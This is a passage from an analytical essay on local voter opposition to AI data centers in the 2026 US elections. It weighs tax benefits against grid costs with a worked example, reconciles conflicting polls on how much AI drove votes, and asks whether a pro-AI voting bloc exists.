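Data centers use a lot of electricity and water, take up land and make noise. They also bring construction work, some permanent jobs, investment and property tax. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' main concerns. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also includes pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years.

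A data center's costs and benefits often fall on different people. Suppose one pays $10 million a year in property tax to a town of 5,000 households, which is worth $2,000 to each household. The electricity company has to build new lines and power plants to supply it, and recovers $40 million a year from its one million household customers, or $40 from each. Households together lose $30 million a year, so the project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if its owners, its workers and the people who use its computers gain more than that.

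On these numbers, people in the host town should vote yes. People in dozens of possible host towns voted no, which suggests they cared about things other than money or doubted the tax revenue would reach them. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. Such a law would remove the $40 charge and make companies build only where the project was worth its full cost. It would not reduce noise or give residents the say they want in what happens to their town.

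It is also easier to organize against a data center than against a decline in hiring, because everyone in a town can see where the data center would be built. The opponents are neighbors who can complain to their local council, and a ballot measure lets them act without raising much money.

The measures are not a random sample, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, but polls suggest that the opposition is widespread. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of November voters were also opposed. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

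Some Illinois communities voted for a moratorium on large data centers, a temporary ban that gives officials time to write rules about power and water. A ban in one town may only move the project to the next, so these local votes restrict AI much less than a statewide moratorium would. Lasher's support for a moratorium in New York is therefore more worrying for the industry than any single town's vote.

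### How much AI mattered to voters

Two polls seem to contradict each other about whether AI decided votes in November. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the smallest share for any item on the list, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

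Both results can be true, because a voter who is angry about a data center and about grocery prices can call each a major factor but will probably choose prices if allowed only one answer. The NBC figure better shows how many people cared, while Buchanan's better shows how many would have voted differently because of AI alone. Buchanan's respondents still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

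Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the same discussion that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, but felt that the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it. A tax cut or a cheaper assistant would not address that complaint, which is closer to Kasy's concern with self-determination than to a dispute over who gets the money.

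### The missing voting bloc

A pro-deployment voting bloc might exist but have gone unnoticed because few campaigns tried to mobilize it. Many of the AI groups' advertisements did not mention AI. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* reports that the crypto industry's advertisements likewise did not mention crypto, and it found no campaign selling voters on the promise of technology. When a candidate backed by advertisements about immigration wins or loses, the result does not show whether voters want faster AI. But the choice of subject suggests that the industry did not believe millions of satisfied users would vote for AI, since it would otherwise have had good reason to appeal to them, as Uber did with its riders.

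The results also bear on economic voting. If voters had credited the governing party with AI-driven growth, that would have helped Republicans in 2026. Republicans lost both chambers, but a president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and the national defeat could obscure a small reward in places with a lot of AI hiring. Researchers could look for it by comparing counties with more and less AI hiring, preferably with a better measure than the one Antoniades and colleagues used for 2024.

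The local votes also don't show that people want to give up AI. Someone in Ohio can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a data center at the end of the street, since the chatbot works just as well with the computers in another state. A vote on AI itself would have to be about whether to accept a slower or more expensive assistant in return for stricter rules, and no ballot in November included that question.
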